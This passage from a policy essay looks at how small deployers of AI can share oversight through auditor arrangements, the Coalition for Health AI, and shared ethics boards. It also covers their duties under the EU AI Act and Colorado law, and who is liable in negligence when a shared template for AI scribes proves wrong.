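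An inspection combines advice with the threat of a fine, and the study cannot separate their effects. But unlike Responsible Care's certifiers, the inspectors examined dangers in the workplace, and the firms neither chose nor paid them.

A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, published by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, found that who pays auditors matters a great deal. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories in the trial, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. A consortium can apply this cheaply by including the cost of audits in its membership fees and choosing each member's auditor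 by lot.

### Who pays for the Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is backed by companies that sell AI, such as Microsoft, and by hospital groups that mainly use it, such as the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health. Founding health systems pledged it $1.25 million, and some start-ups agreed to share revenue with it instead of paying a membership fee, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

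In October 2025 the US health department publicly attacked CHAI. Jim O'Neill, then the deputy secretary, said "They don't speak for us" and warned that the coalition could become a cartel that start-ups felt obliged to join (Becker's Hospital Review, *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*). He also argued that nobody should feel compelled to submit their work to "the analysis of their competitors" (quoted in Gizmodo). The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then wrote that the government must not let CHAI "build a regulatory cartel" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*).

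CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that its 3,000 members include start-ups and smaller providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups*. CHAI defended its work on safety and transparency standards and said it wanted to work with HHS leaders (Gamble, 2025, *CHAI Addresses Criticism Over Standards, Aims to Work With HHS Leaders*).

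The membership figure is only a partial answer to the criticism, because a body with 3,000 members can still let a few large ones decide what its standards require. O'Neill's objection about competitors would have applied most directly to CHAI's plan for a national network of laboratories to test AI products. CHAI has dropped that plan, and Anderson now calls it a mistake. But CHAI's slides from January 2026 still list certification as one of its four lines of work, so the question of who judges whose product remains.

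The department fears standards so demanding that they keep newcomers out, but a small clinic should worry at least as much that a body that depends on suppliers' money may write standards lax enough for every paying supplier to meet. Sharing revenue worsens this conflict of interest, because CHAI would earn more when those start-ups sell more. None of this proves that money has changed any of CHAI's advice. CHAI could reassure clinics by publishing what each supplier pays it and who votes on each standard, and by barring suppliers that share revenue with it from any role in certification.

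CHAI also differs from INPO in two ways that affect enforcement. First, a supplier may gain customers when a rival's scribe fails, whereas a nuclear operator loses when another operator has an accident. Second, INPO can take a stubborn member to a regulator that respects its judgement, while the American health department has said it does not support CHAI. CHAI can still influence its members, but as a private body it cannot bind firms that stay outside it. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes the same point about self-regulation among AI providers, which cannot bind a provider that refuses to join or a deployer that runs an open model on its own computers.

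The quarrel leaves small clinics with little help from either side. In the article that Kennedy praised, O'Neill and the head of the Food and Drug Administration called for fewer federal barriers to AI, so the department was not offering to check the products itself. Some states are setting up "sandboxes", supervised programmes for testing AI in healthcare. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Anderson considers lack of proof that the tools work a bigger obstacle than policy. If the states published the results, including the failures, clinics would get evidence that no supplier had paid for.

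### An ethics board for forty small firms

Small firms outside healthcare could share a board of experts instead of joining a large coalition. In *SCOR*, Torkestani and Mansouri (2025) propose "Shared Ethics Boards", in which small firms pool their money to hire experts who oversee all of them. Firms would begin with two or three high-risk areas, such as privacy and bias, and could buy an outside audit when needed.

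A shared board would see the same chatbot at many firms and could warn all of them when the chatbot went wrong at one. No single customer would provide most of the board's income. But if 40 firms each paid £1,500 a year and an expert cost £800 a day, the board could give each firm less than two days a year. That is enough to question the staff and test one tool, but not to review everything the firm does with AI.

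Torkestani and Mansouri outline a pilot of six to 12 months but have no results from one. Many of their proposed measures count paperwork, such as the share of firms that have adopted a charter and the share of staff who have completed training. They also treat a rate of legal violations and fines at or near zero as a sign that the arrangements work. For a small firm, such a rate is weak evidence, just as a year without injuries is weak evidence that a small railway is safe.

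The firms would also be hiring the board that judges them. A board that tells a firm to stop using its recruitment software may lose that firm's fee, and firms can avoid audits even more easily when they choose when to buy them. The firms could commit to three years of fees in advance, let the board pick which systems it examines, and allow it to tell the other members if a firm ignores its advice.

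Shared resources can survive without a government to police them. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that users had managed together for generations. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her findings to AI. In lasting arrangements, members know who belongs, people who take from the resource also contribute to it, monitors answer to the users, and penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.

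An ethics board could adopt all of these rules, but its members would find cheating harder to notice. Whereas a farmer downstream soon notices when a neighbour takes too much water, a small firm will not notice that another member has stopped testing its chatbot, and it loses little until a scandal discredits the board's badge. The board therefore has to do more of the monitoring itself than an irrigation committee does.

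### What the law expects of a small deployer

A deployer that joins a consortium keeps its own legal duties. INPO's rules explicitly leave each nuclear operator responsible for its own plant, and the main AI laws likewise leave each deployer responsible for its own duties.

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk uses. These include software that ranks job applicants, but usually not an AI scribe that only drafts notes. A hotel with 30 employees that uses ranking software must follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system. If the system becomes dangerous, the hotel must stop using it and alert the supplier and the authorities.

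These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on them in May 2026. The amendments move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate duty to make staff competent with AI has applied to deployers of every size since February 2025, although the Commission also proposed softening it.

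The act's concessions to small firms mainly help those that develop AI. They include simpler technical documents, lower assessment fees and priority access to official test programmes, and the amendments extend several of them to somewhat larger companies. Small deployers get no general exemption from their duties, but they do get a lower ceiling on fines. A small firm that breaches a deployer's duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a hotel with a turnover of €2 million could face a fine of up to €60,000.

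Public bodies, and some private ones, must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they first use it. The act lets them rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the supplier, but they must update any parts that no longer apply. A town council could reuse most of another council's assessment of the same benefits software, but would have to check who applies for benefits in its own town and who reviews the refusals. The act also requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire.

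Deployers and consortia can take on a supplier's duties by accident. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market can become its provider in law. A consortium that rebrands recruitment software for its members would run this risk. A firm would also run it if it set up a general chatbot to rank applicants, a purpose the chatbot's supplier never intended.

Colorado tried exempting small deployers from some duties. Its 2024 AI act required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and publish a statement about their systems. Firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip all three if they used the system as the developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed the developer's impact assessment on to consumers. They still had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, tell people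 about the system and let them appeal against its decisions.

The exemption relied on the developer's assessment, which could not cover a small firm's own choices, such as an unusual cut-off score.

The exemption never took effect. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the requirements for a risk-management programme and impact assessments, so small firms no longer need an exemption from them. It mainly requires firms to tell people when software influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, and let them correct the data and ask for a human review. Small firms would have had similar duties under the old act.

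| Law or standard | What the deployer may take from others | What it must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (mostly from December 2027) | The supplier's conformity assessment and instructions; in some cases an earlier assessment of effects on rights | Oversee, monitor, keep logs, inform people, report serious incidents |
| Colorado's new law (from January 2027) | The developer's documents on the system's uses and limits | Give notice, explain unfavourable decisions, correct data, offer human review |
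| English NHS software standards | The manufacturer's safety case and hazard log | Assess and control the hazards of its own use |

### When the shared template is wrong

Suppose a consortium's template for AI scribes states that doctors don't need to check the allergies a scribe lists, because it copies them from the patient's record. But the scribe sometimes adds allergies that aren't in the record. Because of a false penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes a weaker drug, and the patient is badly harmed.

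In England the patient would normally claim against the practice, which chose the scribe and owed the patient reasonable care. A state scheme covers most negligence claims against general practices. The template would help the practice's defence if a responsible practice could reasonably have relied on it. It would help much less if the practice had already seen the scribe record false allergies and kept following the template.

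Following common practice is not a complete defence in American law either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners had not fitted radios, but the court still held the owner liable, since a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A hundred practices that all used the same careless template could still face claims.

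The patient might also have a claim against the consortium. The closest English precedent concerns Michael Watson, a boxer who suffered brain damage in a title fight in 1991. The British Boxing Board of Control set the safety rules but had not required the right emergency treatment at the ringside. The Court of Appeal held the board liable because it had taken charge of the boxers' safety, had the expertise, and knew that boxers relied on it. A consortium's position looks rather like the board's if it tells practices which checks they can safely omit, and much less so if it only publishes a list of suggested questions.

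Safety certifiers can be liable too. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the same court held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. Courts are more reluctant to hold certifiers liable for purely financial losses. A disclaimer on the template may reduce the consortium's responsibility to its members, but English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence.

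In the EU, a new product liability directive will make software makers liable for injuries caused by defects in software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, even if nobody can prove they were careless. A template is probably not a product under these rules. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive does not treat information as a product either. A patient harmed by a bad template would therefore usually have to prove negligence.

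That proof may be hard to get if a consortium keeps its findings secret. INPO's members may not pass its reports to outsiders and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits, which makes it easier for plant staff to be frank about mistakes. An AI consortium could protect staff interviews similarly but publish every version of its template, with the date and reason for each change. An injured patient could then find out when the consortium learned about the false allergies, and a practice could show which version it had followed.

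A successful claim is also worth only what the defendant can pay. The boxing board had no insurance for Watson's claim. It sold its London headquarters, and Watson accepted about £400,000, far less than the expected damages. A consortium funded by small membership fees, with no building to sell, could pay even less, so a practice should ask to see the consortium's insurance certificate before relying on its template.
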